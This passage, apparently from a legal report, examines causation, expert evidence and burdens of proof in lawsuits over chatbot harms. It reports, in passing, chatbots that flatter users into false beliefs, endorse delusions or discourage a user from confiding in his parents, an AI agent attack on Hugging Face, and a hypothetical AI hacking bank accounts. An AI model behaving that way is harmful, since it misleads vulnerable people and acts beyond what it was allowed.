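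Flattery is a plausible mechanism for harm too. Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed with a mathematical model that a chatbot that flatters its user can lead even a perfectly rational person into increasingly confident false beliefs. Together with the case reports, this reasonably supports the claim that chatbots can worsen delusions in some vulnerable people, but it falls far short of showing a relative risk of two for users in general.

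Better studies of suicide will be difficult because suicide is rare. At the American rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow roughly 170,000 users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the suicide rate. Non-users are also becoming less typical, since almost half of American adults had used AI chatbots by June 2026 (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Comparing people before and after a change to the model would avoid some of these problems, because an update reaches users whether or not they are in distress.

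### The verdict in K.G.M. v. Meta

The closest thing to a full trial of these questions was a case about social media. A 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., or Kaley, said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Under a federal law, Section 230, platforms are generally not liable for what other people post, so she had to blame features such as Instagram's endless scrolling and YouTube's autoplay.

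Meta and Google asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to end the case before trial. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) denied the request and left causation to the jury. On general causation, K.G.M.'s expert, Bagot, said the features could cause this type of harm. On her own case, K.G.M. testified, among other things, that YouTube had contributed to her addiction and social media to her anxiety and depression.

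According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the central question was whether the platforms' design or factors in her own life had caused her injuries. California jurors don't have to choose between the two. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, they decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning that it contributed to the harm and was more than "remote or trivial". An optional sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under a companion instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant can't escape responsibility just because something else was also a substantial factor.

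On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found both companies negligent. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors found that the company's negligence and its failure to warn had each been a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They had deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. MLex cites K.G.M.'s lawyers as saying the vote was ten to two. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each.

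Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) collects similar criticism, including the Wall Street Journal's points that K.G.M. had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child and that most children who use social media have no severe problems. Both facts are relevant, but neither settles whether social media harmed her. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it, and abuse may make a child more vulnerable to a badly designed app.

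The "substantial factor" test makes causation easier to prove when harm comes in degrees. If jurors thought the apps accounted for 30% of K.G.M.'s depression and her childhood for the rest, they could still decide the apps had made her noticeably worse.

Death cases differ because jurors have to decide whether the person would have died anyway. The verdict is therefore more encouraging for people who say a chatbot worsened their depression or delusions than for the families in the suicide cases.

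Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that design features had caused the harm regardless of what content K.G.M. saw. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

No second Los Angeles jury has yet considered the question. A Florida teenager withdrew his suit five days before trial (Law360, *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*). In September, the parties to the next cases argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360, *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Meta then settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*),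 and Snap settled with two claimants, so that trial never began (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

People suing over a chatbot may have an easier task than K.G.M. in one respect. She had to separate the apps' design from videos and pictures that other people had made, whereas a chatbot's developer built the system that produces the words. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think her case is a useful framework for examining AI design. But they also ask how anyone would establish that a chatbot's replies led a person to do something harmful, and the verdict doesn't settle that.

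### What conversation logs and repeated runs can add

A chatbot's log can show every word the chatbot sent a user and when, whereas nobody recorded each fibre an asbestos worker breathed in. The log may also show whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned suicide, whether the user's messages grew darker after particular replies, and what the user planned to do next. Anna's log would be much stronger evidence if she had written what she planned to do, such as "Then I'll take two now."

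Even with the chat logs, the two sides can dispute whether the chatbot caused the harm. In *Raine*, each side relies on different replies from the chatbot. Logs also leave out anything the person didn't tell the chatbot, such as events at home or at school.

Experts can also run the model again, whereas toxicologists can't repeat a patient's exposure. In the earlier example, such runs suggested that a safer design would have prevented about seven in eight of the wrong answers about ibuprofen. But she must also show that following the wrong answer caused her bleeding. If there is a 50% chance that it did, the chance that the safer design would have prevented her injury is about 44% (0.875 × 0.5). She would still lose, and that figure doesn't yet account for the possibility that she would have taken the tablets without the chatbot's approval.

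Repeated runs are less informative for long conversations. An expert can feed the model a user's first 200 messages and see how often it produces the harmful reply. But if a safer model had answered the tenth message differently, the user might never have written the eleventh. The expert could have another AI system play the user, but would have to show that it behaved like that person in distress. The expert also needs the original model version, its hidden instructions and anything it had stored about the user.

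### Human choices between the output and the harm

When a chatbot harms someone, it is usually through a decision made by that person or someone else. Courts don't treat every such decision as breaking the chain of causation. Anna chose to swallow the tablets, but a wrong answer to her question was likely to lead her to do that. A choice is more likely to break the chain, and so protect the developer, when it was hard to foresee or was deliberate wrongdoing.

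Courts have long treated suicide as a special case. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have resisted, the suicide counted as an independent cause and the defendant was not liable. The court was more willing to impose liability on defendants who had meant to cause serious distress. A family suing for negligence under this rule would have to show how the conversations affected the person's self-control, which chat logs don't record directly. But a log of the chatbot discouraging someone from confiding in his parents would at least suggest that it had weakened his resistance.

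Deliberate violence by a user is further removed from the developer. But OpenAI's defence to the Florida State University suit would be weaker if the gunman had described his plans to the chatbot in detail, because the crime would then be the very danger a careful developer should guard against.

Harm can also have more than one cause when a professional relies on AI. If a hospital's triage assistant rates a heart attack as minor and a tired nurse accepts the rating, both mistakes can be causes, because it is foreseeable that busy staff will trust the software. The developer would have a better argument if the nurse had ignored a clear alert from the same system.

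With AI agents, there may be no human choice between the output and the harm. Nobody at OpenAI had to approve each step of the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's losses did not depend on its staff following bad advice. Tracing the damage then mostly means matching server records. The parties would still have to argue about whether OpenAI was careless and whether it should have foreseen the attack.

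### How lay people assign cause and blame

Jurors decide many of these questions by common sense, and two groups of researchers have tested how people apply it when AI is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42.

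The result reversed when the user had ordered the hacking. The user scored 82 and the AI 62, even though the AI still carried it out. Another experiment included a developer that had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI.

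That mostly favors claimants, because people still seem to blame a careless developer who is far removed from the harm. But participants could give everyone a high score, whereas jurors in many American courts have to divide the fault into shares that add up to 100%. They can't assign any to the AI because it isn't a legal person.

Nguyen and colleagues had 199 American mock jurors each read two stories of accidental harm involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. About 36% blamed the AI in at least one story. To see what would happen to the AI's share, the researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

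In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both, rather than to the company. Some of this was rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, the shift remained in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%.

One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the same person assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000, her maximum compensation would have fallen from $90,000 to $75,000 under the common rule that deducts her share of the fault. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the company would have owed $30,000, compared with $55,000 if it had taken on all of the AI's fault.

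Real juries hear days of evidence and argue with one another, so the effect may be smaller in court. A claimant's lawyer would still be sensible to explain early that the AI's behaviour resulted from its developer's choices. A jury could accept that a chatbot's answer injured Anna but reduce her compensation because she trusted it.

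## Which expert evidence courts admit

Jurors can weigh an expert's opinion only if the judge lets them hear it. The evidence on causation in Anna's case is evenly balanced only if both her doctor and the developer's expert testify. If the judge excludes the doctor's opinion because the doctor can't explain how to rule out the ulcer, Anna has nobody left to say that the tablets caused the bleeding. The developer can then ask for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. If the judge excludes the developer's expert instead, Anna will probably win on causation.

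When many people sue over the same product, a ruling on one expert can decide many of their claims. More than 5,000 people say the weedkiller paraquat gave them Parkinson's disease. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois (2024) describes Martin Wells as the plaintiffs' only expert on general causation. The judge found "methodological red flags" in his analysis, excluded it and gave the defendants summary judgment in four cases on the same day, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a pro-business group that favours strict screening of experts.

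Judges sometimes take up this question first. In the litigation over whether Tylenol taken in pregnancy causes autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the parties gathered evidence on general causation before anything else. A second article by the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) reports that they never needed to gather the rest. If a judge organised the chatbot suits this way, families whose experts failed would never see most of the developer's documents.

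### From general acceptance to reliability

The older American standard comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court refused because the test had not gained "general acceptance" among specialists in its field. Under *Frye*, a judge has to find out whether specialists accept a method but doesn't have to evaluate the science. The drawback is that courts can exclude a sound new method until specialists accept it.

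The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in the Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Judges now have to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable and whether it bears on the facts in dispute. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists accept it. None of these is decisive. The Court told judges to examine methods rather than conclusions, and to leave "shaky but admissible" evidence to cross-examination.

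Two later decisions expanded the judge's role. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with huge doses. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court allowed a judge to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about similar evidence and both be upheld. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience. The expert in that case had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect.

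Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The testimony must be based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. This was already the law in principle, but the committee that drafts the rules found that many judges were leaving these questions to the jury.

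The amendment confirms a second burden of persuasion, which comes before the one at trial. If a judge thinks there is a 45% chance that an expert's method is reliable, the jurors will never hear the expert's opinion, even if it would have persuaded them together with the other evidence.

### The tests in California and New York

State courts choose their own tests. *Social Media Cases* (2025), a Los Angeles Superior Court ruling by Judge Kuhl on expert testimony, sets out California's test. A judge excludes an opinion if it is speculative, if it relies on material that experts can't reasonably use, or if the material it relies on doesn't support the expert's reasons. The test resembles *Daubert*, but the judge "does not resolve scientific controversies". California also keeps a version of *Frye* for new scientific techniques.

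Two recent appeals show the limits of what courts admit. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), three experts blamed diesel exhaust for a railway worker's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded them because no study had linked the two. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose merely because researchers haven't finished their work. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the expert relied on one trial in which a diabetes drug was associated with more hospitalizations for heart failure. He admitted that the result could have been chance, and he ignored other studies of patients that found no such link. The appeals court upheld his exclusion.

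New York still uses *Frye*, and its highest court has applied the test strictly in toxic tort cases. In *Cornell v. 360 West 51st Street Realty* (2014), a tenant blamed mould in her building for her illness. Her expert cited studies that found an association between damp buildings and symptoms like hers. The court held that an association was not enough to show that scientists generally accept mould as a cause.

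A psychiatrist who thinks that chatbots can cause psychosis would therefore have a better chance of testifying in San Francisco than in Manhattan. Defendants can often move a suit from state to federal court when the parties come from different states, but generally not when the claimant sues them in their home state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California's rules on experts will probably apply in the California suits.

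### Bendectin and benzene

Federal judges first excluded the Bendectin experts under *Frye* because the experts had never published their reanalysis of earlier studies. After the Supreme Court changed the test, Kozinski excluded them again under *Daubert*. Because they had done the work for the lawsuit, he wanted either peer review or a precise account of their method. That requirement could be a problem in chatbot cases, since an expert who reruns Anna's question will nearly always be doing so for her lawyer.

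Before judges settled on excluding this evidence, some juries accepted it. In 1987 a Washington jury awarded one boy's family $95 million, but a federal appeals court's ruling in 1990 left the family with nothing. The Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients for morning sickness in 2013, which suggests the judges were right to doubt these experts.

Claimants can sometimes get expert evidence admitted without a large body of epidemiology. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with products containing benzene, developed a form of leukaemia too rare for a conventional study to easily detect a link with benzene. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, combined several kinds of evidence. Benzene was already known to cause the broader group of leukaemias to which Milward's belonged, it damages chromosomes in blood-forming cells, and some drugs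 that act on those cells in a similar way cause Milward's own disease. Smith used Hill's considerations to judge which explanation best fitted this evidence. A trial judge rejected the method, but in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) a federal appeals court accepted this "weight of the evidence" approach.

Kogan (2020), in *Traditional Tort Actions Analyses*, reports the common criticism that nobody can test how an expert weighs evidence or calculate the method's error rate, as *Daubert* requires. The criticism has some force, because two careful experts can weigh the same evidence differently and neither can prove the other wrong. But epidemiologists also use judgment when they decide that an association is causal. A judge can at least check whether the expert considered the contrary evidence and explained each step.

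Milward still lost. The judge excluded his expert on specific causation, who could not rule out that his leukaemia was among the majority of cases with no known cause. The appeals court upheld that decision in 2016.

A psychiatrist could make a similar argument about chatbots and delusions from case reports, experiments on flattery and a patient's conversations. That argument would be weaker than Smith's because he started from the agreed fact that benzene causes closely related cancers, and there is no comparable fact about chatbots yet.

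### Whether the choice of test matters

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation published a study in 2001 of 399 opinions by federal trial judges from 1980 to 1999. After *Daubert*, judges excluded a growing share of challenged evidence until around 1997, when the share began to fall. The share of challenges that ended in summary judgment rose from 21% to 48%, and more than 90% of those judgments went against claimants. Judges don't write opinions about every expert, so the figures may overstate how often they exclude experts. The fall in exclusions after 1997 may mean that lawyers had stopped offering weak experts.

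The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, avoided part of that problem by surveying federal judges about their most recent civil trial with experts. In 1991, 75% of the judges said they had admitted all the expert testimony without limits, compared with 59% in 1998.

In 2005, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested whether a state's choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* matters. Every federal court applies *Daubert*, so if defendants thought it stricter than *Frye*, those sued in a *Frye* state would have more reason to move their cases to federal court. Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in 1997 while New York kept *Frye*, so defendants in Connecticut should then have moved fewer cases to federal court, relative to those in New York. They found no significant difference, and a comparison covering more states gave the same result.

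Their method measures what defence lawyers expected rather than what judges did, and lawyers move cases for other reasons too. Still, the studies are compatible, because *Daubert* may have made judges everywhere more suspicious of experts, whichever test they apply. Some judges also don't understand *Daubert*'s terms. In a survey of 400 state judges that Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published in 2001, only 6% could clearly explain what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and only 4% could explain an error rate. Anna's judge may therefore affect her prospects more than her state's test does.

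### The rulings on social media experts

The rulings closest to the chatbot suits come from the litigation over social media addiction. In September 2025 Judge Kuhl admitted ten of eleven experts on general causation, excluding only a clinician, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025) reports that none of the experts may discuss the companies' intent. Without a ruling like this, K.G.M. might never have reached a jury.

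One of the ten, Gary Goldfield, had reviewed five years of meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) and applied Hill's considerations. The companies objected that he had lumped every platform and every mental harm together. A federal judge in the Tylenol litigation had criticised experts for the same kind of lumping. Kuhl distinguished that case because its claimants were suing over only two disorders, while those before her alleged a wide range of harm. She thought the companies were really attacking Goldfield's conclusions, which they could do in front of the jury. She did exclude his opinion that the companies knew or should have known about the danger to children.

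Kuhl also raised the possibility that claimants might not need these experts at all. Bloomberg's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that she asked at a hearing whether users could testify themselves that social media had caused some of their distress. In federal litigation over the cholesterol drug Lipitor, a court had not let claimants say that the drug caused their diabetes. However, people can notice that an app upsets them but not that a pill is changing how their bodies handle sugar. That difference could help a user who became depressed. It would help much less in a suicide case, because the user is dead and cannot describe the distress.

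In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the claimants' evidence on causation. Meta argued that social media addiction doesn't appear in the DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) repeats her earlier answer that the omission doesn't settle the matter, partly because researchers have studied social media for more than a decade since the manual came out in 2013. Families could give the same answer if OpenAI objected that "AI psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis, though they would have fewer years of research to cite.

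Defence lawyers think she was too lenient. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) argues that the experts stretched general research on social media to cover particular design features, and that the judge left the jury to decide questions that the 2023 amendment assigned to her. Another judge of the same court was stricter with parents who claimed that lead and arsenic in baby food had caused autism and ADHD. According to Mondaq's *A Recipe for Exclusion*, that judge heard three days of testimony from the parents' experts and then excluded their evidence on general causation, in a litigation with more than 100 pending cases. The evidence was different, so both rulings could be right, but they show how hard it would be to predict whether a federal judge would admit expert evidence on chatbots.

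### Evidence about AI under both tests

An evaluation of a model is the easiest kind of expert evidence to admit. Suppose Anna's expert puts her question to the original model 1,000 times and gets 80 dangerous answers. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, and the statistical uncertainty is easy to calculate. The true rate is probably between 6.3% and 9.7%. Under *Frye*, nobody would dispute that repeating a test and counting the results is an accepted method.

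The arguments would be about how the expert applied the method, starting with whether the expert tested the same version of the model that answered Anna. If another AI system marked the answers, the expert also has to know how often it makes mistakes. If it caught all 80 dangerous answers but wrongly flagged 5% of the 920 safe ones, it would add 46 false alarms, and the measured rate of dangerous answers would be 12.6% instead of 8%.

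Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is harder to fit to either test. Skilled testers improvise, so there may be no fixed procedure and no error rate. Under *Kumho Tire*, a judge could still admit a tester's opinion if the tester worked as rigorously in the case as good testers do outside court. The transcript would prove that the model can give a certain answer, but not how often ordinary users get it. An expert who claimed that it proved both would leave the kind of gap between data and opinion that the Supreme Court described in *Joiner*.

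Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal calculations, would have the most trouble being admitted. Suppose a chatbot told a user that his family was plotting against him, and an expert finds an internal pattern that is usually active when the model flatters people. When the expert suppresses that pattern, the model endorses the delusion in 15 of 100 runs instead of 60. Suppressing other patterns of similar strength doesn't change the rate. A federal judge could still reasonably admit the narrow opinion that the pattern contributed to the reply, because the expert tested that opinion against a control.

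The broader opinion, that the chatbot endorsed the delusion because its developer had trained it to please users, needs separate evidence about the training. The method's error rate is also usually unknown, and researchers disagree about how to interpret such patterns, so a New York judge would probably exclude even the narrow opinion. A chatbot's own explanation of its answer would be even weaker evidence, because it is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the answer. Anna can still prove that an answer was dangerous, and that a safer design would usually have avoided it, without knowing why the model produced it.

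Epidemiological studies of users are the kind of evidence courts know best. The method of a well-run cohort study comparing psychosis among chatbot users and similar non-users would meet either test. With the existing research, courts are more likely to reject the inferences experts draw than the methods. A survey that links daily chatbot use to depression doesn't support an opinion about suicide, and a California judge could reject that opinion as a leap of logic even under *Garner*. In New York, the expert would also have to show that scientists generally accept the causal link, which they don't yet. Even an admitted study might not prove specific causation, because of the rule under which courts look for a relative risk above two.

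### When the developer has to call the expert

These rules apply to both sides' experts. In March 2026 Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions by two defence experts, so the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The ruling was for a trial over a Kentucky school district's claims, but the companies settled in May, Law360 reported.

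Losing an expert hurts the party with the burden of persuasion most. If the school district had gone to trial, it would still have had to convince the jury, even with little expert evidence against it. A claimant who loses her only causation expert usually loses the case. Under *Barker*, the developer has to justify its design, and it may have no evidence to do so if the judge excludes its safety expert.

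Suppose judges exclude a third of all AI experts, whichever side calls them, and each side has only one expert. If claimants bear the burden of proof, about a third of them lose before trial, including some with good claims. If developers instead have to prove that the design was safe, they risk losing that issue in a third of cases, including some where the design was safe. Strict screening therefore favours the side that doesn't bear the burden, so moving the burden from claimants to developers would make it favour claimants.

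A developer's expert might testify that a model gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions. That is good evidence about those questions, but an opinion that the model is safe for hundreds of millions of users goes much further, given the known limits of AI evaluations. Anna's lawyer could object to that opinion on the same grounds that developers now use against claimants' experts. The developer would find it easier than Anna would to run more tests before trial.

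Regulators don't have to apply these tests when they review an application. The Food and Drug Administration's scientists can read a weak study and give it little weight. But Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal court before it could suspend a model, and the government's evaluators might have to satisfy Rule 702 there. Judges tend to apply the rule less strictly when there is no jury, and in urgent hearings they often consider evidence they would not admit at trial.

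### Proposed Rule 707

AI systems can also produce the evidence themselves. If Anna asked a second chatbot whether the tablets had made her bleed and it said yes, her lawyer might want to show the jury that answer without calling an expert. Federal rule-makers proposed Rule 707 for such cases. According to Stone, in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party offering "machine-generated evidence" would have had to show, as it would for an expert's testimony, that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods and that the system had applied those methods reliably. The rule would not have affected the original conversation about ibuprofen, because Anna offers it as the cause of her injury, not as correct medical opinion.

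The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Two groups that usually disagree objected to the rule's wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated, and according to the law firm Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, called the rule too broad. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered the subject.

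In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference in the autumn to gather more opinions. Any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin worries about ordinary witnesses rather than experts, who already have to show that their AI tools are reliable. In an abstract that Solum (2026) reprints in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, he writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A developer could exploit the same gap by having an employee, instead of an expert, tell jurors that an automated checker had rated its model safe.

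### Whether strict screening suits a young science

Supporters of strict screening think courts should wait for scientists. Law360's *Courts Must Stick to the Science on Digital Addiction Claims*, written by defence lawyers, quotes the former judge Richard Posner: "Law lags science; it does not lead it." Jurors may trust an expert for having impressive credentials or a confident manner. Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, was taken off the US market in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects, although studies did not support the link. A wrong verdict about a chatbot could similarly lead developers to remove a feature that helps many people.

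The opposite view is that waiting for better studies favors the companies being sued. A claimant usually has only a few years to sue, and a good study of chatbots and suicide could take longer. The law professor Margaret Berger argued in 1997 that requiring strict proof of causation also rewards companies for not studying their products, since a company that looks for harm may create the evidence that claimants need. This argument is particularly strong for AI, because developers can compare how users fare before and after a change to the model, and outsiders mostly can't.

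Berger proposed letting claimants recover without proving causation when a company had failed to investigate serious risks, which would make developers pay for many injuries they didn't cause. Judges could take the less drastic step of admitting an expert's narrow opinion and excluding the broad one. They could let a psychiatrist tell jurors that chatbots can worsen existing delusions, and explain how weak the evidence is, but not claim that chatbots commonly make healthy people psychotic. Kuhl did something similar when she excluded one of Goldfield's opinions and admitted the rest. This is unlikely to satisfy defendants, who would have to rely on cross-examination to show the jury how little the narrow opinion proves.

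Judges can also appoint their own experts. In the 1990s litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not link implants to the diseases many women blamed on them. By then the implant maker Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy. A similar panel could help a judge who doesn't understand how AI evaluations work. But Ramakrishnan expects claimants to have trouble finding independent experts, and the judge would have the same trouble. The panel would also need the developers' data.

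## Who holds the evidence

Many people think developers should bear the burden of proof because they hold most of the evidence. Ray Barker won in California with a version of that argument, but the parents in *Schaffer* made a similar argument and lost.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, worked out when the argument holds. They mean the burden of production, and they want to keep lawsuits cheap. The side with the burden presents evidence only if the evidence supports it, and the other side can save its money. A court should therefore give the claimant the burden when:

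probability that the claim is true × claimant's cost of proving it < probability that it is false × defendant's cost of disproving it

Suppose Anna claims that an AI developer was careless. Proving this would cost her $200,000, while proving that it was careful would cost the developer $40,000. Assume each side pays for evidence only when it is right. If 30% of such claims are true, putting the burden on claimants costs an average of $60,000 per case and putting it on developers costs $28,000, so the developer should bear it. If only 10% are true, the averages are $20,000 and $36,000, so Anna should bear it even though her evidence costs five times as much. The burden should therefore depend on how often claims are true as well as on what each side's evidence costs.

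The other half depends on what the court already knows. If nine in ten defendants are careful and claimants' costs are 50% higher than defendants', as Hay and Spier assume, the claimant keeps the burden unless carelessness makes the accident at least six times as likely. In the earlier example, careless developers' models approved the dangerous combination eight times as often as careful developers' models, so even Anna's ordinary wrong answer would move the burden to the developer. She would still have to prove facts about herself, because she can do so more cheaply than the developer can disprove them.

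Hay and Spier's model includes the cost of evidence but leaves out the harm from wrong verdicts. They also assume that both sides know what the evidence shows, whereas Anna does not know what the developer's tests found. They concede that if defendants have the burden, some people without a good claim will sue in the hope of a settlement.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, asks which rule makes people behave better outside court and reaches nearly the opposite answer. He finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party has the burden of proof. Anna would then have to prove carelessness, which she can do only if she can get the evidence.

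### Seven things a claimant lacks

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that AI companies usually have and their opponents don't. The table applies the list to Anna.

| What the developer has | What Anna could prove with it | What she has otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How often the version she used approved the combination | One wrong answer, and tests of a newer version |
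| Data used to train and test it | That it learned from web pages with bad drug advice | A wrong answer of unknown origin |
| Internal documents | That managers knew about the errors before release | A former employee's word against a manager's |
| Logs from other users | That hundreds of people got the same answer and some complained | A single incident |
| Expertise | What the test results mean, and which tests a careful developer would run | Documents she can't interpret |
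| Computing power | The rate of a rare fault | Too few runs to find it |
| Software tools | That her test reproduced what users saw | Results the developer can dismiss as badly set up |

The last three get less attention than the model and the data, but a claim can fail for lack of any one of them. If a harmful reply appears once in 1,000 runs, an expert limited to 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

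Cen and colleagues also point out that one kind of access can often replace another. If the developer has good records of its tests on drug interactions, Anna may not need to run the model at all. This makes trade secrets less of an obstacle, because a judge can let the developer keep its most valuable secrets and hand over other evidence that proves the same point.

### Discovery and its limits

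American claimants get most of this evidence through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents, inspect equipment and question witnesses under oath. The material must be relevant, and the cost of producing it must be proportionate to the case. If the developer objects that its test results are trade secrets, the judge can issue a protective order, which might let Anna's lawyers and expert read the results but forbid them to show anyone else. This protects the developer's secrets, but the next person the chatbot injures may have to fight for the same documents.

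Defenders of the ordinary rule can argue that discovery solves the problem, because it transfers information without shifting the burden of proof. Hay and Spier are less sure, because discovery is itself costly. The developer knows which of its files are useless, but Anna has no reason to believe what it says about them, so her lawyers will sensibly demand those files and pay somebody to read them.

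Cen and colleagues describe a worse difficulty, which they call a "Catch-22". The claimant has to justify a request for evidence, but the justification is often in the evidence itself. Their clearest example comes from criminal courts, where defendants have asked to inspect the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In 2015 a California court refused, partly because published studies had already described and validated the method. A New Jersey court granted access in 2021 after noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies before the court. The defendant in that case could also cite an audit of a similar program, which had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had that program's code only because another court had ordered its release.

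Courts refused access in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele disputes that Cen and colleagues found. Those were mostly criminal cases about one product, so the figure can't be used to predict outcomes in chatbot suits. Some judges in chatbot suits have been more willing to order disclosure, as in the Jane Doe case.

Even a well-funded party can have difficulty examining evidence that an AI company holds. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the company gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the results on one machine disappeared. The lawyers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the machine had been used.

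Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. The claimant must first show that she can't prove her case with what she has, but could with what the developer has. The judge then divides the benefit of the access she wants by the risk to the developer, and compares the result with the same ratio for the least access that would reproduce the basic facts of her claim. For Anna, that minimum is probably a chance to question the old model. Suppose this is worth $100,000 to her and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $10,000, a ratio of ten. Test records worth $60,000 to her, at a risk of $5,000, have a ratio of twelve, so she gets them. A full copy of the model might be worth $150,000 to her but put $5 million at risk, so she doesn't get it. In the last step, the developer can offer an equally useful substitute.

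The arithmetic looks more precise than it is, because a judge would have to guess most of the figures and the developer would supply the estimate of its own risk. But the starting point is sensible, because it gives a person with a recognised claim at least the access that the claim needs, and the developer can't block that access by calling the information a trade secret.

### When the records are gone

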